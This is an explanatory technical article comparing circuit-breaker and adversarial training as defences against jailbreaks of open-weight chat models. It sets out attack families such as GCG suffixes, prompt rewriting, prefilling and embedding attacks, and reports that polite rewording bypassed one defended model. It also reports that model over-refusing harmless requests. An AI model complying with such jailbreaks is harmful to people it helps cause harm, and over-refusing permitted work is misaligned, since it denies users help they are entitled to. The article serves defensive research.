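# Circuit-breaker training and adversarial training for language models compared on cost and attack coverage

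## The task and the terms needed to compare the methods

A large language model is a neural network that continues text, and a chat model is one that developers have trained further to answer users. Part of that training teaches the model to refuse certain requests, such as help with a cyberattack or a chemical weapon. A jailbreak is an input that makes the model give the harmful answer anyway. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) compared 18 attack methods on 33 models and found that every model did badly against at least one attack.

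Developers have two main ways to retrain a model so that jailbreaks work less often. Adversarial training, which began in image classification, searches for inputs that break the model and then trains the model to behave well on them. Circuit-breaker training, which Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, needs no such search. It is designed to alter the internal states that accompany harmful text, so that the output becomes incoherent once the model starts on a harmful answer.

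Suppose a developer has a chat model of perhaps 7 or 8 billion parameters, plans to publish it, and has a fixed amount of processor time for making it harder to jailbreak. Anyone can download the parameters (the weights) of an open-weight model and run it privately, beyond the reach of the developer's filters and monitoring, so the protection has to be in the weights themselves. The developer also cannot list every attack in advance. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper, Schulze and colleagues, 2024) points out that the space of inputs is too large to search exhaustively, and that models trained on some attacks tend to fail on different ones. In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026), which covers seven models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, attacks that disguise the wording of a request had the highest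 pooled success rate and succeeded at least sometimes on every model.

### What happens inside a chat model

Before a model computes anything, software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model then replaces each token with a vector of a few thousand numbers, its embedding. A stack of layers processes these vectors in turn. In the notation of Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*, layer $l$ computes

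$$\mathbf{h}_l = T_l(\mathbf{h}_{l-1}) + \mathbf{h}_{l-1}$$

where $\mathbf{h}_0$ holds the embeddings and $T_l$ is the layer's own computation. The vector that a token has after a given layer is its hidden state at that layer. From the last hidden states the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, one token joins the text, and the process repeats.

Tokens are discrete, with nothing halfway between two of them, while embeddings and hidden states are continuous. An attacker or a trainer can therefore change embeddings and hidden states by any small amount and follow a gradient to the most damaging change. Much of the difference in training compute between the methods comes from this distinction between discrete and continuous inputs.

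Refusal training is the usual baseline. Developers pair harmful requests with refusals and adjust the weights to make the refusal more probable (the "toward" term) and often to make the harmful answer less probable (the "away" term). The resulting change seems to be shallow. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, cite a range of work suggesting that such fine-tuning mostly suppresses a harmful capability rather than removing it. Zou and colleagues similarly argue that once an attack gets past the initial refusal, the model can still reach the states that produce harmful text.

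Retraining every weight takes a lot of memory, and most of the work discussed here avoids it with low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA freezes each original weight matrix $W_0$ and learns a small correction beside it:

$$W = W_0 + AB$$

$A$ is tall and narrow, $B$ is short and wide, and their shared dimension is the rank. For a 4096 by 4096 matrix and a rank of 64, $A$ and $B$ together hold about 524,000 numbers, or 3% of the 16.8 million in $W_0$. The proportion can be lower over a whole model. In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), adapters of rank 64 on every attention and feed-forward matrix came to about 2.1% of the parameters.

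LoRA also lets the developer adjust the model after training by multiplying $A$ by a constant. *MIXAT* (2025), which trains on rewritten prompts and embedding changes together, tested constants between 0 and 1.5. Attacks succeeded less often as the constant rose, but above 1 the models began to refuse too many harmless requests.

### Attack families and the access they need

An attack family is a group of attacks that work the same way. Seven of them matter for the comparison:

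- **Optimised suffixes.** A search finds a string of tokens that, at the end of a request, makes a harmful answer likely. The best-known search, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), needs the weights, though a suffix found on one model sometimes works on another.
- **Machine-rewritten prompts.** A program, usually another language model, rephrases the request, often over several rounds. Methods such as PAIR and TAP need only ordinary chat access.
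- **Human-written jailbreaks.** People write and share prompts that get around refusals. Chat access is enough.
- **Translation.** The attacker puts the request in another language, again with chat access only.
- **Prefilled answers.** The attacker writes the opening words of the model's own answer. This works on any open-weight model and on commercial services that let the caller start the answer.
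- **Changes to embeddings or hidden states.** The attacker alters the model's vectors directly, which requires the weights.
- **Changes to weights.** The attacker fine-tunes the refusals away, which requires the weights or a service that offers fine-tuning.

Zou and colleagues call the attack on input embeddings an unrealistically strong threat model. That is fair for a model behind a commercial interface, where users can send only text, but much less fair for a published model, because any attacker who downloads it has the access needed for all seven families of attack.

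### Attack success rate, the judge and HarmBench

The usual yardstick is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer. Mazeika and colleagues define it for a harmful behaviour $y$, an attack method $g$ and a target model $f$ as

$$\mathrm{ASR}(y,g,f) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big(f_T(x_i),\,y\big)$$

The attack method produces $N$ test prompts $x_i$, the model generates a $T$-token answer to each, and the judge $c$ returns 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 otherwise. With one prompt per behaviour, the average score over behaviours is the share of prompts that get a harmful answer.

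HarmBench is a set of harmful requests with a fixed procedure for scoring the answers. It has 510 behaviours, 400 text-only and 110 involving an image, with 410 reserved for testing and 100 for tuning. Its designers fixed the answer length at 512 tokens after finding that length alone could change the ASR by up to 30% under the cruder metrics of earlier papers.

The HarmBench judge is a fine-tuned version of Llama 2 13B, except on copyright requests, where a program checks for the protected text. An answer counts as harmful if the model does what the request asks or clearly tries to, so malicious code counts even if it does not run. This rule is meant to keep an incompetent model from being rated as safe, but it can also count broken answers from circuit-broken models as harmful. Simko and colleagues describe an attack that reaches a high ASR against a circuit-broken model under this judge,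 although the answers soon become repetitive and are mostly unusable. Models trained to refuse in a coherent sentence produce fewer such answers, so the judge probably overstates ASR more for circuit breakers than for adversarial training.

Other judges also make mistakes. Sheshadri and colleagues checked the verdicts of their GPT-4o-based judge by hand and estimated that in some cases most of the "successful" attacks were false positives. In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, the ranking of the seven models changed with the measure of success. ASRs from different papers are therefore hard to compare, even for attacks with the same name.

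Small test sets also make the scores less precise. To save compute, *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) tested on 40 HarmBench requests, and *MIXAT* did the same in its main experiments. With 40 requests, each success changes the score by 2.5 percentage points, and zero successes is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate of up to about 7%.

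When attackers will try everything, a defender cares less about any single attack than about the at-least-one ASR, the share of requests for which at least one attack in a set succeeds. *MIXAT* proposed this measure, and its results show that it can be much higher than the success rate of any single attack. On a publicly released Zephyr-7B trained with small changes to its embeddings, no attack in the set succeeded on more than 42.5% of requests, but at least one succeeded on 70%.

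An unseen attack comes from a family that the developer did not use in training the model under test. Such an attack may still have influenced the choice of training settings. Zou and colleagues trained on no attacks, but they chose their settings by looking at ready-made attack prompts from the HarmBench tuning set. An adaptive attack is designed or tuned with knowledge of the defence, which makes it the harder test. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) lists a weakness of each approach that adaptive tests should probe. Adversarial training can overfit the attacks used in training, and circuit breakers leave room for bypasses specific to the altered states. Even strong results on both kinds of test are limited evidence of robustness. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites the security researcher Nicholas Carlini's observation that finding a harmful text input is a hard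 discrete search problem, so a failed search may only mean that the search was not good enough.

A model that refuses every request has an attack success rate (ASR) of zero, so researchers also report usefulness. Common measures are MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions), MT-Bench (graded conversation) and the share of harmless requests that the model answers.

### The min-max formula

Adversarial training has a standard statement, which Xhonneux and colleagues take as their starting point. Written as an average over $n$ training examples, it is

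$$\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\; \max_{\delta_i\in T(x_i)}\; L_\theta(x_i+\delta_i,\; y_i)$$

The inner maximization represents the attacker. For each prompt $x_i$ with desired answer $y_i$, the attacker searches a set of permitted changes $T(x_i)$ for the change $\delta_i$ that gives the model the highest loss $L_\theta$, meaning the worst behaviour. The defender then adjusts the weights $\theta$ in the outer minimization to reduce that worst-case loss, averaged over the examples. Training alternates between these two steps, and the search for a strong attack before each weight update is called the inner loop.

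For chat models, the inner loop usually searches for the $\delta$ that makes one particular harmful answer $\hat{y}$ most probable, because an attacker rarely wants just any bad output. The outer step then applies the toward and away terms of refusal training with that $\delta$ in place. A further term on ordinary conversations usually keeps the model from learning to refuse everything.

Most of the compute required depends on the choice of $T(x)$. If it contains every suffix of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000, there are about $10^{90}$ candidates and no smooth path between them. If it contains small changes to each embedding, up to a radius $\epsilon$, a few gradient steps are enough to find an attack. The resulting embeddings generally don't correspond to any real text, so the defender has to hope that resistance to them carries over to text attacks.

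The radius is also a free choice, and it sets how strong an attack the model faces in training. For latent adversarial training (LAT), which applies the changes to the hidden states, *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* uses a radius of 2.0 and *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) uses 6.0. The figures are not directly comparable because the setups differ, but they are a reason to ask for the settings when a developer reports that a model "has had LAT".

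### Where each method perturbs and where it puts its loss

The methods differ in where training perturbs the model (the tokens, the embeddings, the hidden states or nowhere) and in where it measures the error on harmful material (the output text or the hidden states).

The comparison covers five methods. R2D2, by Mazeika and colleagues, trains against GCG suffixes. CAT, by Xhonneux and colleagues, and its variant CAPO train against changes to embeddings. Latent adversarial training (LAT) trains against changes to hidden states. Representation Rerouting (RR), the main circuit-breaker method, turns the hidden states on harmful text away from their original direction and has no inner loop. The fifth method combines RR with LAT.

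| Where the perturbation is applied | Loss on output text | Loss on hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | Refusal training | RR |
| Tokens | R2D2 | (none of these methods) |
| Embeddings | CAT, CAPO | (none of these methods) |
| Hidden states | LAT | RR combined with LAT; nearest case: Simko and colleagues |

The rows overlap more than the table shows. Embeddings are the hidden states before the first layer, so *Same Question, Different Words* (2025) treats changing them as a special case of LAT. Sheshadri and colleagues perturbed embeddings and four hidden layers together in their jailbreak experiments, and *MIXAT* covers both tokens and embeddings.

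The bottom right cell is the least settled. Simko and colleagues insert a small trained attack module at a randomly chosen layer, which pushes the model towards harmful answers, and apply a loss to the resulting hidden states. But they also replace RR's loss with a more general one that pulls harmful states together and away from harmless ones, so their model differs from plain RR in both the loss and the adversary. The work of Sheshadri and colleagues also falls in this cell, because they add LAT to RMU, a method for removing hazardous knowledge that also works on hidden states. Their aim was unlearning, and the result is not a test of jailbreak resistance.

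The best-known comparison between circuit breakers and adversarial training is hard to interpret because RR and R2D2 differ on both axes. Zou and colleagues report an average ASR of 9.8% for a Mistral 7B model trained with RR and 31.7% for one trained with R2D2, across nine attacks and a no-attack condition. R2D2 may have done worse because it trained against only one narrow kind of attack or because its loss supervised only the output text, and these figures cannot separate the two causes. A cleaner test changes one axis at a time, for example by comparing refusal training with RR, or CAT with LAT.

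The models in that comparison also started from different versions of Mistral 7B. Zou and colleagues applied RR to the instruction-tuned version, while Mazeika and colleagues built R2D2 from the base version, which had no chat training.

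## Running adversarial training on optimised suffixes

R2D2 (Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense) follows the min-max formula more literally than the other methods in the comparison, because its inner loop searches for real tokens that an attacker could append to a request. Mazeika and colleagues published the method in February 2024 alongside HarmBench. They trained against GCG because they had found it most effective against models that resist most attacks, such as Llama 2.

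### How GCG searches, and why it is slow

GCG works with a harmful request, a suffix of arbitrary tokens and a target string, which is the opening of an answer that complies. It changes the suffix so as to reduce

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GCG}} = -\log f_\theta(t \mid x)$$

where $f_\theta(t \mid x)$ is the probability that the model with weights $\theta$ gives to the target $t$ after the prompt $x$. At each step a gradient suggests which token swaps might make the target more likely. The gradient is only a rough guide, because tokens are discrete. GCG therefore tests a batch of candidate suffixes on the model and keeps the best one. Xhonneux and colleagues count 513 model evaluations per step.

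The suffix does not have to mean anything or stay close to any original text. In image classification, by contrast, the attacker can usually make only small changes, and adversarial training smooths the classifier's behaviour around each image. Mazeika and colleagues argue that when any input is allowed, adversarial training has to restrict what the model will output.

One full GCG attack on a 7B model takes about 20 minutes on an A100. R2D2 trains on eight attacked prompts in each of 500 weight updates, so running every attack from scratch would require 4,000 attacks and about 1,330 A100-hours, compared with the 128 A100-hours the actual run took.

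Generating the attacks once and training on that fixed set takes the least compute. Jain and colleagues tried this in 2023, with a static set of harmful prompts and an adversary that did not optimise against the model during fine-tuning. Mazeika and colleagues describe the result as negative. One likely reason is that a suffix is fitted to particular weights. Old suffixes may stop working just because the weights have changed, while a new search finds others that the model was not trained on. Also in 2023, Ge and colleagues generated new attacks four times during training. R2D2 instead attacks the current model before every weight update, and it saves compute by never running an attack to completion.

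### One R2D2 update, step by step

R2D2 keeps a pool of 180 test cases, each a prompt paired with its own target string. The pool persists through training, an idea Mazeika and colleagues took from work on fast adversarial training for images.

1. Draw 8 test cases at random from the pool.
2. Run 5 GCG steps on each of them against the current weights, and keep the improved prompts in the pool.
3. Compute an away loss and a toward loss on the 8 updated prompts, and a utility loss on ordinary conversations.
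4. Update the weights to reduce the combined loss.
5. After every 50th iteration, reset a random 20% of the pool (36 cases), so that the suffixes stay varied.

The two losses on harmful prompts are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{away}} = -\log\big(1 - f_\theta(t_i \mid x_i)\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{toward}} = -\log f_\theta(t_{\text{refusal}} \mid x_i)$$

These are the away and toward terms of refusal training, with one fixed sentence as the refusal. The away loss lowers the probability of the output that GCG has just optimised the prompt to produce. The utility loss is the ordinary supervised fine-tuning loss on UltraChat, a large set of general conversations.

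The derivative of the away loss with respect to $\log p$, where $p$ is the probability of the target string, is $p/(1-p)$. This is 1 when $p$ is 0.5 and only 0.01 when $p$ is 0.01, so the loss has a strong effect on a suffix that has nearly succeeded and almost none once the target is improbable. That is a sensible safeguard against training too far, but $p$ is a product over all the tokens of the target. A 20-token target whose tokens are each 80% likely has $p \approx 0.012$, so the loss as written has little effect on it, although the model is still quite likely to begin the harmful answer.

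Xhonneux and colleagues tried the R2D2 form of the away loss in their training on embedding changes and could not find a model that was both robust and reasonably useful. They minimise $\log p$ itself, whose derivative is always 1, so the training signal never fades. However, this away loss tended to dominate training, and models that took it too far stopped answering harmless requests, so the researchers added a cut-off. Their result with embedding attacks does not prove that the R2D2 form is wrong for suffixes, but a developer should plot the away loss separately from the start.

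### How strong the training attacks become

Since R2D2 never runs a full attack, the robustness it teaches depends on how far each suffix gets before a reset. Five numbers determine this. If $n$ cases get $m$ GCG steps per update, the pool holds $N$ cases, and a fraction $K$ goes back to the start every $L$ updates, the average suffix receives

$$G = \frac{m\,n\,L}{N\,K} = \frac{5 \times 8 \times 50}{180 \times 0.2} \approx 56$$

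Each case gets about 11 GCG steps in the 50 updates between resets and survives five such periods on average, which would give it about 55 steps over its life. Because the run lasts only ten periods, the average over all suffixes that ever enter the pool is nearer 40. Xhonneux and colleagues put a full attack at hundreds of thousands of model evaluations, which means at least 400 steps or so at 513 evaluations per step. With these settings, the model therefore trains mostly against attacks that are an eighth finished or less.

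The suffixes are also out of date most of the time. With 8 draws from 180, each case is refreshed about once every 22 weight updates, and its suffix then gets five GCG steps to adapt to a model that has been learning to resist it. If the model improves faster than the suffixes do, the pool fills with attacks that no longer work, and the training loss is low because the attacks are weak rather than because the model is robust.

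The published accounts disagree about the schedule, however, and the disagreement changes the answer.

| | Mazeika and colleagues | Xhonneux and colleagues' count |
|---|---|---|
| Weight updates | 500 | 2,000 |
| Prompts attacked per update | 8 | 32 |
| GCG steps per attacked prompt | 5 | 5 |
| GCG steps in the whole run | 20,000 | 320,000 |
| GCG steps per suffix before reset, with 180 cases and 20% resets | about 56 | about 222 |

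Xhonneux and colleagues took the batch size of 256, including 32 harmful prompts, from the instructions in the HarmBench code repository. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), where several of R2D2's developers work, released the weights as *zephyr 7b r2d2*, but the model card is empty, so it can't be used to check these figures.

The running time suggests that an estimate of 56 GCG steps per suffix may be too low. The reported run took 16 hours on eight A100s, or about 115 seconds per weight update. At 20 minutes for 400 or more steps, one GCG step takes at most 3 seconds, so 40 steps split across eight processors should take at most 15 seconds. If each processor attacked eight cases of its own, the search would take up to 120 seconds, which is close to the observed time, and each suffix would receive eight times as many steps. This is only an inference from rough timings. Anyone who reruns R2D2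 should log the number of GCG steps behind each suffix and the GCG loss after each refresh, because a model described as "trained with R2D2" could have faced anything from a light attack to a nearly full one.

### What the developer has to choose

R2D2 trains on GCG alone. Mazeika and colleagues saw smaller gains against attacks unlike GCG, especially rewritten prompts, and suggested that training may need several different attacks at once. The pool could include cases from several attacks, since the algorithm doesn't require them all to come from the same search, but slower attacks would take up more of the budget.

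A larger pool or more frequent resets give more varied suffixes but make them weaker, as the formula for $G$ shows. Removing the resets does not help much in a short run. With 8 cases per update and 500 updates, even a suffix that is never reset receives only about 111 GCG steps on average. Bringing 180 cases to 400 steps each would take about 1,800 updates. A developer with less compute can shrink the pool, but the model may then memorise a few dozen suffixes.

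A single fixed refusal sentence is easy for the model to learn and easy to detect when counting refusals. But training on it also rewards the model for producing that sentence whenever certain surface features appear, whatever the request means.

In the batch that Xhonneux and colleagues describe, ordinary conversations, which serve as the utility data, outnumber harmful prompts by seven to one. R2D2 starts from a base model, so it also has to learn to chat from this data. Mazeika and colleagues report an MT-Bench score of 6.0 for R2D2, against 6.5 for the instruction-tuned Mistral 7B. Xhonneux and colleagues measured 5.74, against 7.28 for Zephyr 7B, which is the natural comparison because it is a chat model built from the same base.

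### Refusing the phrasing instead of the harm

The best-documented failure of R2D2 is that its refusals depend on how a request is worded. The harmful requests in HarmBench and similar training sets are mostly commands, such as "Tell me" or "Give instructions". Xhonneux and colleagues noticed in conversation with the R2D2 model that it refused "Tell me a story" but complied when the request began with "Could you please". The same rewording also got it to answer a harmful request that it otherwise refused.

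Xhonneux and colleagues tested this observation with two small sets of requests. The first has 40 harmless requests in the command style of HarmBench, and a person checked the responses for refusals. Zephyr 7B answered all of them, while the R2D2 model answered 17, or 42.5%. With only 40 requests, the uncertainty runs from about 29% to 58%, but even 58% would be too low for a chat product. The second set rephrases harmful requests politely. The R2D2 model gave harmful answers to 5 of 40, or 12.5%, while a GCG attack on 40 HarmBench requests obtained none. The 12.5% may be too low, because Xhonneux and colleagues found cases in which the judge wrongly marked an answer as safe. Zephyr gave harmful answers to 52.5% of the polite requests, so most of the R2D2 model's protection did carry over to polite wording. The loss of usefulness was larger than the loss of protection under polite wording.

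Standard benchmark runs don't reveal these unnecessary refusals. MMLU is usually run without the chat template, the markers that tell a model it is in a conversation. Without it, the R2D2 model scored 61.7, slightly above Zephyr's 60.3. With the template on, R2D2 refused 308 of 5,700 exam questions, while Zephyr refused none. Developers therefore need to measure both usefulness and safety in the mode that users will encounter.

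HarmBench's results contain a related sign that drew less attention. Its standard requests are short and self-contained, and its contextual requests come with a supporting document. With no attack, Zephyr complied with 83% of standard requests and 86% of contextual ones, while the R2D2 model complied with 1% and 48%. Many models are more likely to comply with contextual requests, so the training is not responsible for the whole gap. But adding optimised GCG suffixes to the contextual requests lowered the R2D2 model's compliance from 48% to 21%. The model has probably learned, in part, to treat a meaningless suffix as a signal to refuse.

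Training on suffixes is not the only reason models refuse harmless commands. Phi-3-Mini, a 3.8B model that Xhonneux and colleagues trained on embedding changes with the same HarmBench data, also refused 35% of them, while a Zephyr model trained in a similar way refused almost none. Both kinds of training used the same harmful requests, so the obvious fix is to add harmless commands to the utility data and phrase the harmful requests in many styles. These changes take little compute compared with the GCG search, but Xhonneux and colleagues left better datasets to later work.

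Attack success is also a poor guide to when training should stop. *Dynamic Adversarial Fine-Tuning Reorganizes Refusal Geometry*, a 2026 comparison of R2D2 with plain supervised fine-tuning on a 7B model, found that R2D2 reduced the success rate of fixed-source HarmBench attacks to zero at early checkpoints. A rate of zero cannot distinguish a good checkpoint from one that refuses too much, and fixed-source attacks do not adapt as the model changes. Testing the model on harmless commands at every checkpoint takes almost no compute and would catch the problem that Xhonneux and colleagues found.

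### Shorter and precomputed suffixes

Longer suffixes make stronger attacks but take more memory and time to find, so later work on discrete training has looked at using shorter ones. Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* that resisting a suffix of length $M$ only requires training on suffixes of length proportional to $\sqrt{M}$.

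Their theory uses a much simpler system than a chat model. A one-layer linear transformer receives worked examples of a regression problem and has to predict the answer to a new one. The attacker appends $M$ further examples and may shift each of their inputs by a limited amount to make the prediction as wrong as possible. After adversarial training with $M_{\text{train}}$ such examples, the bound on the error under an attack with $M_{\text{test}}$ of them depends on

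$$\frac{\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}}{M_{\text{train}}}$$

If an attacker makes the suffix four times longer, the defender therefore only needs to double the length of the training suffixes. This result comes from linear regression, which is far removed from jailbreaks, so the experiments are stronger evidence. Fu and colleagues ran GCG adversarial training at several suffix lengths on five open models. Suffix attacks succeeded more often as the ratio of the square root of the attack length to the training length rose. Training with 20-token suffixes cut the success of attacks of up to 120 tokens by at least 30% in every experiment. The training used only a toward loss and a utility loss, so it can give some protection against suffixes without an away loss.

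This helps a developer on a small budget, who can keep the suffixes at 20 tokens and use the saved compute for more GCG steps per suffix. However, a 30% cut can still leave many attacks working, and the result is not evidence about attacks that don't use suffixes.

*Snare* (2026) instead targets the attacker's search, constructing "trap suffixes" in advance that are intended to reshape the loss landscape the search has to cross. R2D2 has a similar side effect, since Mazeika and colleagues found that GCG could no longer reach a low loss against their trained model. Carlini's caution about failed searches applies to both.

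## Running adversarial training on continuous perturbations

R2D2 uses most of its compute to search for adversarial tokens. In May 2024, Xhonneux and colleagues published two methods, CAT and CAPO, that search for small changes to the embeddings instead. Ten gradient steps are enough to find a strong attack, so the trainer can compute a new one against the current weights for every harmful prompt in every batch, without keeping a pool of partly optimized suffixes.

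### The attack inside CAT

CAT (continuous adversarial training) pairs each harmful request $x$ with a harmful answer $\hat y$ and a refusal $y$. The attack adds a vector $\delta_i$ to the embedding of each token $i$ in the request, and no vector may be longer than $\epsilon$:

$$T(x)=\{\delta : \|\delta_i\|_2\le\epsilon \text{ for every token } i\}$$

The attack can move each token's embedding anywhere within a ball of radius $\epsilon$ around it. Embedding norms differ between models, so $\epsilon$ is set relative to the model's average embedding norm. At a setting of 0.05, each token can move by up to 5% of that average. This limit is small for each token, but the attack can adjust all the embedding values together, and a 20-token request to a 7B model has about 82,000 of them.

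Each step moves the perturbation in the direction that makes the harmful answer more likely:

$$\delta^{t+1}=\delta^{t}+\alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta \log f_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta^{t})\big)$$

The sign function keeps only the sign of each gradient entry, so every number in the embedding moves up or down by $\alpha$. If $\delta_i$ ends up outside the ball, the trainer shrinks it back to length $\epsilon$.

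Take an embedding with only four numbers, a radius of 0.05 and a step size of 0.02. The gradients here are invented for illustration.

| Step | Gradient | $\delta$ after the step | Length | $\delta$ after shrinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.8, −0.1, 0.3, −2.0) | (0.02, −0.02, 0.02, −0.02) | 0.040 | unchanged |
| 2 | (0.5, 0.2, 0.4, −1.5) | (0.04, 0, 0.04, −0.04) | 0.069 | (0.029, 0, 0.029, −0.029) |

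To a first approximation, step 1 raises the log-probability of the harmful answer by 0.02 × (0.8 + 0.1 + 0.3 + 2.0) = 0.064, which makes the answer about 6.6% more likely. A step of the same length along the gradient would have raised the log-probability by 0.087. The sign rule produces a smaller increase, but its step size does not depend on how large the gradients are.

### CAT's loss and its cut-offs

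After ten such steps, the trainer holds $\delta$ fixed and updates the weights. The loss has the same three parts as R2D2's, with the weights that Xhonneux and colleagues used for CAT:

$$-0.5\,\log f_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)\;+\;0.5\,\log f_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta)\;-\;\log f_\theta(y_u\mid x_u)$$

These are the toward, away and utility terms, in order, and $(x_u, y_u)$ is an ordinary conversation. Each batch of 64 has 56 ordinary conversations and 8 harmful requests. Training updates only the LoRA adapters, and the model runs in 4-bit precision to save memory.

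Both loss terms for harmful prompts use the same $\delta$, which is optimized to make the harmful answer more likely. An attack that made the refusal less likely would be a harder test of the toward term, but it would need a second inner loop, and Xhonneux and colleagues left it for later work.

The away term has a cut-off at −5, which keeps it from dominating training, and the toward term has one at 0.5. The paper's description of these cut-offs doesn't match its printed formula. According to the description, the trainer clamps losses below the threshold. The formula instead cuts the slope to a thousandth when the loss is above the threshold, which would nearly switch off training on the prompts where the model does worst. Anyone who reimplements CAT should follow the description. The effect of the −5 cut-off also depends on whether the code sums the loss over the answer or averages it over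 tokens. With an average, −5 means that each token of the harmful answer has a probability of about 0.7%. With a sum, a long answer passes the threshold while each of its tokens is still quite likely.

### How CAPO drops the utility data

CAPO (continuous adversarial preference optimisation) uses the same embedding attack with a different loss. It adapts preference training, which shows a model a better and a worse answer and rewards it for ranking them correctly. The score for one example is

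$$h=\log\frac{f_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)}{f_{\theta_0}(y\mid x)}-\log\frac{f_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta)}{f_{\theta_0}(\hat y\mid x)}$$

where $\theta_0$ is the original model, which sees the request without the attack. The loss is $\big(h-\tfrac{1}{2\beta}\big)^2$. The published objective puts a minus sign in front, apparently carried over from a related loss, but a squared error has to be minimised as it stands.

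Suppose the original model, without an attack, gives the refusal a log-probability of −2 and the harmful answer −20. Under attack, the current model gives them −15 and −4. Then $h = (-15+2)-(-4+20) = -29$. With $\beta=0.25$ the target is 2, so the loss is $(-29-2)^2 = 961$. If training brings the values under attack to −1 and −21, $h$ is 2 and the loss is zero. Increasing $h$ further raises the loss again, so the target serves the same purpose as CAT's cut-offs.

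Comparing against the original model discourages drift, which is why CAPO can train without ordinary conversations. It also makes the result depend on the original model's behavior. If the original model prefers the harmful answer by 18 units of log-probability, a score of $h=2$ only reduces that preference to 16. CAPO should therefore work best on a model that already refuses plain harmful requests.

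A later replication fits that expectation. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, reran CAPO on three 7B models. Llama 2 complied with 2.5% of plain harmful requests before training and none afterwards. Mistral's rate fell only from 80% to 67.5%, and Zephyr's fell from 82.5% to 25%. Xhonneux and colleagues tuned CAPO on Gemma 2B and Phi-3-Mini, so poor settings for Mistral may explain part of the gap. Either way, a developer whose base model rarely refuses should start with CAT.

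### What the ablations support

In the most informative ablation, Xhonneux and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma and Phi-3-Mini with the CAPO loss but no perturbation. The success rate of GCG changed by −2.5 points on one model and +2.5 on the other, which is one request out of 40 in each case. Another preference loss, NPO, did no better when trained without perturbations. The protection therefore comes from the perturbation rather than the refusal examples, at least for losses of this kind on small models.

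Training may need fewer than ten attack steps. One-step CAPO computes a single gradient per attack and sets the step size equal to the radius. On Gemma, it lowered GCG success by 62.5 points from a starting rate of 70%, compared with 52.5 points for the ten-step version. The difference is four requests, which is too few to show that one step is better. The one-step version also reduced usefulness slightly more, lowering MMLU by 2.5 points instead of 1.4. GCG was the only attack in this test. In image classification, one-step training sometimes produces models that resist one-step attacks but few others, so a developer who tries it should check the result with a multi-step attack.

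The radius and $\beta$ control how much usefulness the developer gives up for robustness. Seven Gemma models trained with CAPO ranged from near-total protection to almost none. The most protected model had a GCG loss of about 14.9, where a high loss means the attack is failing, and an MMLU score of zero. The least protected had a GCG loss close to zero and an MMLU score of about 39, the same as before training. In the paper's main text, a larger radius and a smaller $\beta$ are associated with more robustness and less usefulness. The appendix gives the opposite effect for the radius, which is probably a mistake, because a larger ball contains every attack in a smaller one.

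The loss of the embedding attack was also closely correlated with the GCG loss across the trained models ($r=0.99$, $p=0.0075$). If the significance test was the usual one, these values imply that there were only four models. The correlation is still enough to justify using the embedding attack as a quick check during training, but the developer also needs to run text attacks before release.

### Moving the perturbation into the hidden states

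In latent adversarial training (LAT), the trainer runs the request up to some layer $l$, changes the hidden states there and lets the remaining layers finish the computation. He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, write the objective for a classifier as

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb E\Big[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)+\lambda_{\text{adv}}\max_{\tilde H\in\mathcal B(H_l(x),\epsilon)}\ell(f_\theta(x;\tilde H),y)\Big]$$

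$H_l(x)$ denotes the hidden states at layer $l$, and $\tilde H$ is the perturbed version that replaces them. The first term keeps the model accurate on clean inputs, and $\lambda_{\text{adv}}$ sets the weight on attacked inputs.

This form is untargeted because the attack is only optimized to make the correct output less likely. Casper and colleagues trained models this way in early 2024 and found that in some cases they were better at forgetting triggers planted by poisoned training data. To defend against jailbreaks, Sheshadri and colleagues made LAT targeted, using the same kind of attack and the same toward and away terms as CAT.

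Attacking only a hidden layer $l$ saves some computation, because the layers below it run only once and each attack step needs gradients only through the layers above. The saving disappears if the trainer also perturbs the embeddings, as Sheshadri and colleagues did. Perturbing a hidden layer can reach internal states that no small change to the embeddings would produce.

LAT has proved hard to tune. *MIXAT* used the official code to train two versions on Zephyr 7B, each with a different way of preserving usefulness. The version that penalises drift from the original model's outputs on harmless prompts (LAT KL) kept its MMLU score, but at least one attack still succeeded on 97.5% of requests. The version that fine-tunes on harmless conversations (LAT SFT) lowered that rate to 52.5%, but its MMLU score fell from 56.2 to 22.9. On Llama 3 8B, at least one attack succeeded on 40% of requests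 against the publicly released LAT model and 67.5% against a retrained one. The retraining therefore did not reproduce the released model, which could be due to the settings, the data or chance.

Refusal feature adversarial training (ReFAT), which Yu and colleagues introduced later in 2024, replaces the search with a fixed operation. It builds on the finding that a single direction in the hidden states does much of the work in refusals. The trainer estimates this direction as the difference between the average hidden states on harmful and harmless requests, scales it to length 1, and removes it from the hidden states $h$ on harmful requests:

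$$h'=h-\hat r\,\hat r^{\top}h$$

ReFAT suppresses a refusal direction in the model's activations during training, so the model has to learn to refuse without that signal. The trainer updates the direction as the weights change. The attack takes very little compute because its inner loop needs no gradient steps. However, ReFAT trains the model against only one way of suppressing refusals, so it doesn't cover jailbreaks that work through other internal changes.

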